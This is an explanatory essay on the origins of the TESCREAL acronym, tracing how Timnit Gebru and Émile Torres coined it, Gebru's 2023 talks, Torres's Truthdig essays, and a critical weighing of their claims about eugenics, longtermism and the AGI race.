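# The TESCREAL Acronym: How Gebru and Torres Coined and Published It

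## Who coined TESCREAL, and what its letters stand for

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, modern Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The word came out of a paper that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres were writing together by early 2023. They treat the seven as a connected whole, the "TESCREAL bundle", and argue that it grew out of eugenics and helps explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI system able to do most or all of what human minds can do. A "TESCREAList" is someone who belongs to the bundle, though Gebru and Torres have defined belonging in more than one way.

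Gebru researches algorithmic bias. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when, by her account, the company fired her over concerns she had raised. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Her irritation with the ideologies began earlier. At a live event in 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled an acquaintance telling her, more than ten years before, about an Effective Altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had said that saving the world meant working on AI. At the time she could avoid people who talked like this, because they were on the fringe of her field. Then they began funding some of its largest companies, and she came to feel that "they're actually preventing me from doing my job".

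Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is a former transhumanist and longtermist. In a 2023 interview with Kelly Hayes, host of the Truthout podcast *Movement Memos*, they described losing their Christian faith at about 20 and discovering transhumanism around 2005, through a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its dangers horrified them at first, but they decided that nobody could stop the technology, joined the movement and grew enthusiastic. Torres counted themself a longtermist until about 2019 and has attacked the movement since; in an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) they called themself an "ardent apostate". Torres knew the literature behind the paper from years of contributing to it, while Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she read it only "when I absolutely have to".

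### The seven ideologies

The letters roughly follow the order in which the ideologies appeared from the late 1980s on, as Torres (2023) explained in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published that June in the online magazine Truthdig.

- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to turn human beings into "posthumans", who might live indefinitely, think far better than anyone now alive or have new senses. Its modern form dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, though the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957.
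- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It formed in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute and had a busy email list.
- Singularitarianism centres on the Singularity, a moment when technical change outruns human understanding, perhaps because an AI has begun to improve itself in a runaway loop. Singularitarians expect this to be good and want to help bring it about.
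- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering spacetime itself. "Modern" separates it from the Russian Cosmism of the late nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose members try to reason better about large questions. It is not the rationalism of Descartes.
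- Effective Altruism (EA) is a movement for using evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, for instance with one's donations or career.
- Longtermism grew out of EA. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time".

Torres defines longtermism more strongly than MacAskill does. On Torres's account, longtermists hold that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future, because so many more people could live then. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people, while 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If one simply multiplies numbers by probabilities, a one in 10^46 chance of helping 1 per cent of those digital people, or 10^56, counts for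 more than certain help for everyone now poor. MacAskill's definition doesn't commit anyone to this, since "a key priority" leaves room for others. How radical the "L" sounds therefore depends a good deal on which definition a writer uses.

The first four ideologies are easier to group with each other than with the remaining three. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism "just variations of transhumanism". Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who opposes the acronym, says something close to this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan defines transhumanism much as Torres does, as the belief that people should develop and use enhancement technologies. Brennan then describes Extropianism as the belief that humans should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds, and treats Cosmism as a near-synonym. Torres connects these four to the other three through their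 history, saying that transhumanists started Rationalism and that EA emerged when Rationalists turned to ethics. Religion News Service's reporter instead writes that EA arose "in tandem" with Rationalism.

Torres concedes in Truthdig that Extropianism is "mostly defunct". They kept its letter because the movement shaped what followed and passed on its values, such as "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation", to the ideologies that absorbed it. The acronym is therefore partly a record of where these ideologies came from, and someone today can count as a TESCREAList without ever having met an Extropian.

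### AGI and the two waves of eugenics

AGI has no standard definition. Hayes said that it usually refers to a system whose cognitive abilities match or exceed those of humans. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Torres credits Goertzel with naming AGI in 2007, which matters to the thesis because it means that the leading modern Cosmist named the industry's goal. Gebru said that she had not known what Cosmism was until she and Torres read Goertzel's early book on AGI for their paper.

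Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves that differ in method. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population by controlling who had children, which takes many generations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the published paper traces this wave to Francis Galton's work after Darwin and separates its two techniques: getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children (positive eugenics) and preventing the "unfit" from having any (negative eugenics). Second-wave eugenics, Gebru and Torres's term for later proposals, would use genetic engineering and other technologies to alter people within a single generation. The institute's summary dates this wave from the 1990s, but Torres, speaking at the live event, started with the genetic engineering of the 1970s.

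Transhumanism belongs to the second wave of eugenics because of its methods, but Torres argues that it descends from the first. Huxley, who did much to develop the idea, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres adds that philosophers class transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", a label meant to distinguish it from the authoritarian programmes of the last century. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemned the coercion in those programmes and rejected their racialist and classist assumptions. If that disavowal is sincere and general, the link to Huxley shows where transhumanism came from but is weak evidence of what transhumanists believe today. Torres and Gebru therefore need evidence that the old attitudes survived, and in January 2023 Torres published what they had found.

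### Bostrom's email

In 2022 Torres came across an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In it he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres asked everyone in the thread whether the email was genuine, and one participant confirmed that it was. Torres also asked Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator of Bostrom's, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom then published the email himself, with an apology.

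Torres told this story in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the opening essay of a series Torres curated. The series page, Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), dates the essay to 23 January 2023. Other outlets also covered the affair. Biopolitical Times' *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* discussed it alongside the recent troubles of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been EA's best-known donor.

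The email is authentic and its content is plain, but Torres's inference from it is less secure. Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still holds the view, because he called the slur repulsive in his apology but left open whether genes play any part in differences between groups, a question he said lay outside his expertise. Torres also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. In it, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intellectually talented people might have more children than others. This was a central worry of first-wave eugenicists, so the passage is evidence that one of their themes carried over. The passage does not mention race, though, and Torres bases the racial reading on birth rates at the time and on a study that Bostrom and Sandberg cited in a later chapter.

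Much of the essay's remaining evidence is about association: who cited the political scientist Charles Murray, or who appeared on a podcast with someone who had defended him. Torres grants that some effective altruists and longtermists hold none of these views, but says that influential members express or tolerate them. The follow-up in Truthdig, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, separates two arguments that the January essay had combined. One is about the genealogy of longtermism, and the other is about its present connections with people who have expressed racist, xenophobic, ableist or classist opinions.

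The January essay criticizes longtermism but does not use the word TESCREAL. In it, Torres quotes Gebru as having repeatedly written on Twitter that longtermism is "rooted in eugenics" or even "eugenics under a different name". Gebru was therefore publicly claiming that longtermism descends from eugenics before either of them had published the acronym.

### How the paper produced a word

Gebru started the collaboration. She said at Truthdig's live event on 28 July 2023 that she was interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement" and had approached Torres about a paper on it. The paper was to cover why people want to build AGI and what they imagine it will do. She had expected a loose connection between eugenics and the AGI movement, but while working on the draft she decided that the link was direct, which surprised her.

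The draft was hard to write clearly because each time Gebru and Torres introduced an influential person, they had to list the ideologies that person had been involved with and remind the reader of institutions and funders from earlier pages. Torres called the result "unmanageable", and Gebru said it was almost impossible to get to the point.

Their example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and anticipates the Singularity. He is a close colleague of Goertzel, the Cosmist. He also has ties to the Rationalists and the effective altruists, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He helped to found longtermism as well. Listing all this left little room in a sentence for anything else, and the draft needed many such sentences. The acronym let Gebru and Torres write "TESCREAList"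 instead.

Bostrom is about as favourable an example as Gebru and Torres could have picked, but even he fits the seven ideologies unevenly. Torres describes him as holding or helping to build transhumanism, Extropianism and longtermism. He is linked to Cosmism through a colleague, and to EA partly through an office lease. These links show that the circles overlapped, but they don't settle whether the people in them shared one worldview. The acronym makes that question easy to overlook because it covers founders, sympathisers and friends of either with a single word.

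### Who gets the credit

"I coined the term", Torres wrote in the June 2023 essay, "in an as-yet unpublished academic paper, co-written with Gebru". Further on, they wrote, "I proposed the acronym". They told Hayes the same thing that year. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) and R.U. Sirius's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* also credit Torres alone with the term, but both are later interviews with Torres, so they add little independent support.

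Other accounts credit both Gebru and Torres. The notes to Dave Troy's podcast episode *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres* (2023), which came out on 14 June, the day before Torres's essay, credit the two with coining the acronym "together". Truthdig's publisher, Zuade Kaufman, introduced the July event by saying that they had coined it while Torres was curating the eugenics series. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, Gebru's own institute, credits them with coining the term in 2023 in their paper. Brennan, who has no stake in the matter, also credits both.

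Gebru and Torres shared a stage in July and did not dispute who coined the acronym. Torres said only that "the acronym was proposed", without saying by whom. Gebru said that the people it describes attend the same conferences and join each other's movements, and "that's why we made it, you know, one acronym".

These statements are compatible if "coin" can mean either creating the acronym or adopting it for a paper. Torres most likely created it, since they say so explicitly and nothing Gebru said at the event contradicts it. Gebru and Torres then adopted it for a joint paper that Gebru had initiated to address a question of her own. The exact date is less certain. DAIR's "2023" and Kaufman's remark both point to the months around the first Truthdig essay, and Gebru was using the word in a conference keynote by February. The January essay does not use the word, which fits a coinage at about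 that time but does not prove it, because Torres may have been holding it back for the paper. The drafts or the pair's correspondence would be needed to establish the exact day or who first said the word aloud.

### Four claims

The thesis behind the acronym consists of four claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the others. For example, the race to build AGI might do harm even if the ideas behind it had no connection with eugenics.

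- Descent: the seven ideologies grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and still carry some of its discriminatory attitudes.
- Unity: the seven overlap so far in their ideas, members and institutions that they form a single movement.
- Influence: this movement, along with the pursuit of profit, is a main reason why companies are trying to build AGI.
- Harm: the race produces systems that hurt marginalised groups and centralise power, while those running it, in the words of the abstract that DAIR reproduces, use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

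## Gebru's talks and Torres's thread, February to April 2023

Gebru presented the argument to an audience of engineers more than a year before the paper came out, in her keynote "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI" at the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, held the conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. The organisers had asked for papers on attacks against machine-learning systems, on privacy and fairness, and on building machine learning safely into larger systems. Researchers from the AI company Arthur attended, and its *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) mentions practitioners from firms such as Nvidia and Intuit alongside the academics.

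### The keynote

Arthur's researchers thought that people at technology conferences usually don't ask whether anyone should build these technologies at all. Gebru addressed that question directly, and her answer for AGI was "a resounding no".

Most of Gebru's recorded talk is about the history of effective altruists and neighbouring movements, which leads into her argument about AGI. Bausch (2023), a blogger who thought the talk should be required viewing, described it as an overview of the origins of AGI "boom or doom" cults and was left wondering who benefits now. About 37 minutes into the recording, Gebru turns to what people imagine AGI will be. At about 47 minutes, she begins explaining why she thinks AGI is inherently unsafe.

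Arthur's researchers also noted Gebru's point that merely giving the impression of having achieved some form of AGI can harm people. The point was topical because ChatGPT was about ten weeks old. It holds even if AGI is impossible, since some people who believe a chatbot understands medicine will trust it with medical questions whether or not it does.

These accounts give the order of the argument but few of its steps. More detail is available from two talks Gebru gave soon afterwards, at Stanford on 15 February and, by video, at Middlebury College in Vermont on 24 April. The Middlebury talk had the same title as the keynote, but she may have added to it in the ten weeks between the two. The details below show what she was arguing that spring, though the Raleigh audience may not have heard all of them.

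### Stanford and Middlebury

About 150 students and affiliates came to the Stanford talk, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). Gebru told them that AGI has roots in first-wave eugenics and that the advocates of both talk about utopia and apocalypse. With AGI, the utopians are "paradise engineers" who hope to abolish suffering, while others expect humans to lose control of the machines. The resemblance is real, but it's weak evidence of descent from eugenics in particular, because many religions and revolutionary movements also promise paradise and warn of catastrophe.

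Gebru argued that anyone who wants to enhance human beings has to say what an enhanced human is like, and that transhumanism therefore creates a hierarchy of people like the one first-wave eugenicists drew up. That doesn't always follow, since a vaccine improves people in one respect without implying that the unvaccinated are worth less. The argument also requires the premise that transhumanists rank people on the trait they want to enhance. Gebru seems to have supplied one at Middlebury, where she said that second-wave eugenics rested on hereditarian assumptions about who possesses intelligence.

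That detail comes from one of three students in a Middlebury class who wrote posts about the talk, all titled *Learning from Timnit Gebru* (Macalintal 2023; Canonigo 2023; Gallop 2023). Macalintal also recorded that Gebru compared definitions of AGI, including those of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Gebru concluded that the term is not well defined, and that the definitions implied something like a god, able to work out what to do in any situation. She had asked the Stanford audience why anyone would attempt to build "some undefined system that kind of sounds like a god".

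At Stanford, Gebru had also asked "utopia for whom?" At Middlebury, according to Canonigo, she asked who gets to decide what utopia is. One of her examples there was medicine, where the rich would keep seeing real doctors while the poor took their problems to the AGI. Another was people displaced by climate change, whose situation an AGI would not fix.

Gallop's notes are the most detailed on present harms. Gebru said that companies take data without permission, that workers abroad moderate horrific content for little pay, and that large models harm the environment. She also said AGI had attracted more than $10 billion, drawing funds away from small organisations that do one thing well, such as language technology for African languages. She finished by objecting to how AGI's supporters talk about machines escaping human control. People build and deploy these systems, she said, and science-fiction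 language lets those people avoid responsibility. She wanted regulation, smaller and more focused models, and collective action.

### Why an undefined system can't be made safe

Gebru's safety argument relied on history less than any other part of her talks. She told the Stanford audience that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems" and that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice". Canonigo reported that Gebru made the same complaint at Middlebury, that a system meant to do everything has no narrow, well-defined uses.

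The reasoning appears to be that engineers test a system against a description of what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions, and nobody can write such a description for a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone. If a hospital wants software to transcribe doctors' notes, someone can collect recordings from that hospital, count the errors and decide how many are tolerable. Testers of an all-purpose system would not know what to test or when they had finished.

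This is a good argument against a company that offers one model for every purpose and calls it safe without saying for what, but it doesn't justify the word "inherently." A developer can restrict a general model to a few uses and test it on those, or can test for particular failures, such as leaking private data, that would be bad in any use. Gebru is right that such tests won't show that the model is safe everywhere, but they can make it safer, and people accept programmable computers on a similar basis. Her two complaints about AGI are also in some tension. If nobody can say what AGI is, it is hard to say which companies are trying to build it, except by taking their word for it.

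Gebru made this argument without mentioning eugenics, and some of the people she was criticising noticed that they could accept it. On 6 March, an effective altruist shared the recording with others in the movement and predicted that they would agree with a lot of the closing section on safety. Readers voted the recommendation down. One suspected that the talk was bad on purpose to attract clicks. Another, who had skimmed the talk from the 37-minute mark, called that suspicion very unfair but found nothing groundbreaking in what Gebru said. This reader also thought she was naive on some issues and too focused on harms to marginalised groups.

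Even so, this second reader agreed with her that hype about AGI encourages companies to race. They also thought it legitimate to ask whether people working on AI safety would look after everyone's interests or their own priorities. They accused her of one factual error, her claim that people worried about AI safety encourage others to work at AGI companies, but conceded the point when someone replied that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, was advertising jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. These were only a handful of comments, not a survey of effective altruists, but the talk's harshest critics among them mostly didn't dispute its conclusion about safety.

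Gebru's admirers at Middlebury also found her argument about eugenics harder to follow than the rest of her talk. Gallop agreed with her overall but had hoped for a clearer link between twentieth-century eugenics and AI. Canonigo accepted that link "to some extent". Macalintal found the argument convincing but a little challenging to follow.

Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication, wrote contemptuously that Gebru "believes AGI is a white supremacist fantasy". Its article appeared on 6 April, shortly after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI training. Pirate Wires thought it odd that Gebru attacked the letter as fearmongering, since both she and Yudkowsky ostensibly wanted a halt. She might have done so because, as the Middlebury talk explains, she thinks Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that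 nobody can control draws attention away from the companies that build the machines.

### The first public use of the word

None of these listeners quotes Gebru saying "TESCREAL" in Raleigh. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of links about the paper, describes a 40-minute talk of hers on YouTube as a summary of some of the paper's findings. If that is the Raleigh recording, the term very likely came up there. The Stanford Daily's report doesn't include the acronym, but a short news story could easily have omitted it. The term had certainly come up by the Middlebury talk, because Canonigo wrote out all seven names.

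Gebru therefore probably used the word in public between 8 and 10 February, though no account of the keynote confirms it. The earliest use with a firm date is from 13 March 2023, when Torres explained the acronym in a Twitter thread and said that the paper was under review. Gebru may have tweeted the word before either date, since Torres wrote in Truthdig that June that Gebru frequently mentioned the TESCREAL ideologies on social media.

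### Torres's four reasons

In the thread, Torres gave four reasons for grouping the seven ideologies, and each reason needs different evidence. Torres said the ideologies descend from eugenics, have overlapping communities, have linked worldviews, and have influenced AI researchers.

Torres had already argued for a eugenic lineage in January. For lineage to define the group, it must connect eugenics to all seven ideologies and distinguish them from everything else with the same ancestry. The connection to transhumanism through Huxley is clear. Effective Altruism is a harder case because it also draws on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor, which owes nothing to transhumanism. Lineage also doesn't distinguish the seven from statistics. Galton and other eugenicists founded much of the modern field, as an article recommended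 on DAIR's page describes, yet nobody counts statisticians as TESCREALists. A eugenic attitude that members of the seven still hold could set them apart, and finding one means looking at what they say and do now.

The claim that the communities overlap should be the easiest to check. It holds if people in one of these movements belong to the others more often than similar people outside them do, and if this is true of ordinary members as well as founders. Famous individuals such as Bostrom can't settle the question, because Gebru and Torres chose them for their many connections. Counting members could settle it, for instance by comparing the share of effective altruists who call themselves transhumanists with the share among philosophers or programmers in general. Every effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and takes no interest in AGI would count against a strong version of the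 claim.

"Linked worldviews" could mean that all seven share some belief, or only that each resembles one or two of the others. The weaker claim is almost certainly true, but linking worldviews by resemblance would soon bring in science fiction and much of Silicon Valley. The stronger claim requires a belief that all seven have and most outsiders lack. Hope for a much better world is too common to qualify. Brennan, answering Torres's later comparison of the bundle to a religion, pointed out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The wish to replace human beings with posthumans would be distinctive enough, but MacAskill's definition of longtermism doesn't require it, and someone can be an effective altruist without it.

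The seven ideologies' influence on AI researchers may explain why they are worth discussing, but it can't show that they belong together. Environmentalists and oil companies both influence energy policy without belonging together. To establish the influence, Torres would have to show that some researchers or investors pursued AGI because of these ideas and would otherwise have done something else. The ambition to build AGI is weak evidence by itself, because the founders of AI research already hoped to reproduce human intelligence in machines in the 1950s, decades before the Extropians. Funding is better evidence. According to Macalintal's notes, Gebru told the Middlebury audience that TESCREAList billionaires often fund the big AGI companies and projects. If a company depended on such a donor when nobody else would pay, the donor's beliefs mattered to its existence, even if later investors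 only wanted a return.

### Two routes to the same conclusion

Gebru spent much of the Middlebury talk on harm, which is not among Torres's four reasons. She and Torres drew on the same paper but stressed different parts of it. Gebru moved from eugenics to engineering, asking who has decided what a better human is, what the product is for, and who is harmed while companies build it. Torres was more concerned with the history of the ideas, and at the Truthdig event in July called transhumanism the "backbone of the bundle". Torres saw danger in a way of reasoning: if the future could be good enough and large enough, almost any sacrifice might seem justified to reach it or to avoid losing it. Brennan says Torres's main argument centres on the fondness of effective altruists, Rationalists and longtermists for wild thought experiments, and on what these might imply about how people should act.

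Gebru's point about testing is an objection to companies that build AGI, so it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop. Torres's point can apply to him as well as to the companies. That spring, as Pirate Wires reported, he called for making it legal to bomb "rogue data centers", the sort of extreme measure Torres expects from people who believe that everything is at stake. It isn't clear that utopian reasoning led him to this, since someone who expected AGI to kill everyone alive today could reach the same conclusion without considering posthumans.

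## The Truthdig essays and live event of 2023

The press began using the word while Gebru and Torres's paper was still under review. Business Insider used it on 27 April 2023, three days after the Middlebury talk, and the Financial Times used it on 10 May. On 1 May The Washington Spectator ran Dave Troy's column *Understanding TESCREAL*, in which he went through the seven ideologies and said he had noticed the same overlaps independently. Gebru and Torres appeared on Troy's podcast in June.

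Troy also explained the "C" as Russian Cosmism, whereas Torres uses it for Goertzel's modern Cosmism. He added that one Russian Cosmist had deeply influenced Vladimir Putin's chief of staff. He called the TESCREAL ideologies "integral to the Eurasianist worldview", which holds that Russia leads a civilisation of its own, opposed to the Atlantic West. He placed men's rights activists and pick-up artists close to these ideologies. Troy admitted that bundling so much together might seem "dangerously reductive".

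Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist, once described himself on his Twitter profile as "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He later removed "TESCREAList". In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the term, Torres guessed that Andreessen had realised it wasn't a compliment. A commenter on the post thought Andreessen had been trying to reclaim an insult and had given up.

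### A backbone and a galaxy brain

Torres's first full account of the acronym came out in Truthdig on 15 June 2023. It begins with a vision of the future in which technology brings abundance and immortality, people re-engineer themselves, and trillions of their descendants live among the stars. In this vision, the most direct way to reach that future is to build a superintelligent AGI. Torres then asks what each ideology contributes to the vision.

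Transhumanism is the "backbone" because it supplies the goal of creating posthumans. Torres describes it as a religion that atheists invented in the twentieth century to replace the one they had lost. In this account, people build heaven for themselves, and AGI is the god, or the demon if the project goes wrong. Resurrection comes through cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which Bostrom has signed up for.

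Rationalism is supposed to produce people clever enough to carry this out, but Torres thinks its methods lead to absurd results. Yudkowsky argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for a large enough number of people to each get an eyelash in their eye. Effective altruists apply similar arithmetic to morality. They have argued, for example, that someone might do more good by joining a trading firm and giving away the extra income than by working for an environmental charity. Bankman-Fried took this advice before he founded his cryptocurrency companies.

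Torres traces longtermism's concern with the far future to the early 2010s, when some effective altruists realised that humanity might last another billion years on Earth, and at least 10^40 years if it spread into space. At the live event in July, Torres explained that longtermism is the "galaxy brain" on top of the other ideologies because it combines their themes into a single view of what the future ought to look like. Transhumanism describes the posthumans, and longtermism gives a reason to prioritise their existence over almost everything else.

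Torres sees the dispute over AGI as one within a single movement, whose members all expect advanced technology to make utopia possible and differ mainly over the odds of disaster. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky think AGI would probably kill everyone, while "accelerationists" such as Andreessen think the danger is small and want to develop it quickly. Between them are moderates such as the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause.

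Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit from AI but calls the TESCREAL bundle "no less integral" to the race. The essay's best evidence is about how the AI companies began. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk, who has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", co-founded OpenAI. But the much larger sums that followed came from companies that, as Torres says, expected AI to raise shareholder value. This is consistent with a race that was started by believers and then sustained by investors, but the essay doesn't show whether the two motives are equally important today.

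### What 10^52 lives could justify

Torres illustrates the danger with a sum of Bostrom's. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. The expected number of lives is then 10^50. Now suppose that someone lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Multiplying the two gives

10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom says that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. That is only 10^20 lives, so the comparison Torres quotes is too small by a factor of ten billion. The mistake doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, since the correct figure is even larger. But his reasoning is a strange guide to action if an error that large doesn't change the conclusion. Nobody could measure a 10^-20 change in extinction risk, so anyone with a story about how their project might help can claim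 that it outweighs feeding the hungry.

Torres worries about neglect of this kind. Bostrom once called past catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and Torres thinks people who believe they are saving the world will find social justice trivial. Torres also worries, more alarmingly, that people will do harm for the sake of utopia. The sum only compares the sizes of two benefits, so a person could accept it and still refuse to kill anyone for the larger one. To justify violence, one must also assume that harming people is permissible whenever the total comes out higher. Torres said at the live event that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, though utilitarianism has had a huge influence on the movement.

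Yudkowsky is the essay's example of someone who goes further. When someone on Twitter asked him how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors for "a viable reproductive population", since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". This reply is better evidence of longtermist thinking than his call for strikes on data centres, because setting the limit at a breeding population makes sense only if future generations count for a great deal. But his reasoning doesn't rest on tiny probabilities, because he expects AGI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone.

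Two weeks later, in the Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguished two meanings of "existential risk", human extinction and the loss of humanity's potential. For Bostrom and other longtermists, that potential includes creating posthumans and settling the universe. Torres thinks nobody should care about losing it, because the utopia is unappealing and most of humanity would be worse off in it. Torres argues that some people are already worse off, citing Kenyan workers whom an OpenAI contractor paid as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

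Torres agrees that everyone should care about extinction, since it would kill them and their families, but had come to doubt that AGI could cause it. Bostrom had imagined microscopic factories all over the globe releasing nerve gas at the same moment, and Yudkowsky had imagined artificial microbes that lie dormant in everyone's blood. Torres says doomers have two replies when critics call such stories far-fetched. One is that a superintelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us, but then nobody can say anything sensible about what it would do. The other is that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth worrying about. That reply leads to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over $5. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but with so many supposed victims, multiplying the harm by its tiny probability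 still favors paying.

The mugging is a fair objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who thinks the probability is high. The point about magic is less conclusive than Torres suggests. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without being able to predict the master's moves. But that confidence comes from a long record of games, and nobody in 2023 had a comparable record for superintelligent machines. It was reasonable for Torres to ask for evidence, but the lack of a convincing account of how such a machine would kill people was little reason to dismiss the danger.

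On 23 August, according to Truthdig's list of their articles, Torres published an essay arguing that the pursuit of utopia has repeatedly caused destruction. They had sketched this argument at the live event, when Gebru asked how Torres had left longtermism. Torres gave three reasons: they had started reading scholars who weren't white men, they had found the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than they expected, and they had studied utopian movements that turned violent. Torres said that many of those movements combined a vision of utopia with broadly utilitarian reasoning, and that longtermism has both. Torres presented violence as a possible result of longtermism, not as something longtermists had already committed.

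### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Near the start of the June essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, Torres defines the term as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies" and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples.

Whether Altman counts as a TESCREAList depends on whether links to two of the seven ideologies are enough or he must endorse most of them. Torres connects him to transhumanism because he signed up with a company that preserves brains for later uploading and put $180 million into a start-up that hopes to extend human life. His connection to longtermism is weaker. He has written that "galaxies are indeed at risk" from AGI, but he has also questioned longtermism's branding.

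The stricter definition might still fit Altman, because Torres regards Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so Altman's transhumanism could count for four letters. But then almost any transhumanist would endorse "most" of the bundle by holding a single belief. The looser definition is too broad. It includes an effective altruist who reads LessWrong, gives to malaria charities and doesn't want to create posthumans. Taken literally, "linked" would even cover Torres, a former transhumanist and longtermist.

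The numbers matter because Torres then describes what TESCREALists want and how much power they have. The looser definition makes the group larger and more influential, while the stricter one makes it more likely that its members share a worldview. An argument that counts members by the looser definition but describes them by the stricter one will exaggerate the movement. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* Torres proposes another test, that a TESCREAList must want to create posthumans, and adds that Gebru may not agree.

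### Gebru on money, utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres discussed the bundle together at an online event that Truthdig held on 28 July 2023. Gebru traced the history of the AGI companies through their funders. She said Musk and Thiel had put money into DeepMind, whose explicit goal was AGI. When Google bought DeepMind, people in the bundle panicked and founded OpenAI. When some people at OpenAI found it not "effective altruist enough", they left and founded Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried and other donors in the bundle. Musk and Thiel are also businessmen who could have hoped for a return, but Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to give money to causes like this one.

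She explained why billionaires like these ideas, which the June essay mostly doesn't do. She called the bundle a secular religion that suits the rich because it doesn't require them to give up their wealth or treat their workers better. Under its teachings, their money and intellect must go to saving humanity. Her example was a racial discrimination case against Musk's company, which seems minor compared with the fate of the galaxy. If she is right, profit and ideology aren't separate causes of the AGI race, since a businessman may favour a philosophy that justifies his business.

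Gebru described the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", because the same people keep offering both. An audience member called Musk inconsistent, and she disagreed. In her view, he warns of catastrophe whenever somebody else controls the leading company, then starts a company of his own. She said he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and announced his company xAI the next day. He announced xAI in July, more than three months after the letter, but he had registered the company in March, before the letter came out, so her point mostly stands. The pattern fits Musk much better than it fits people who have called for a halt without starting a rival company.

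Gebru and Torres didn't quite agree on what unites the seven ideologies. Gebru said that the "REAL" half of the acronym need not be transhumanist, and that the wish to maximise some kind of utility is common to all seven. Torres answered that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian, though many in these movements are. Both concessions are reasonable, but together they mean that neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is a belief that every member must hold.

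Gebru also suggested they might have to include "the new EACC thing", meaning effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Torres joked that the acronym might need to get even clunkier.

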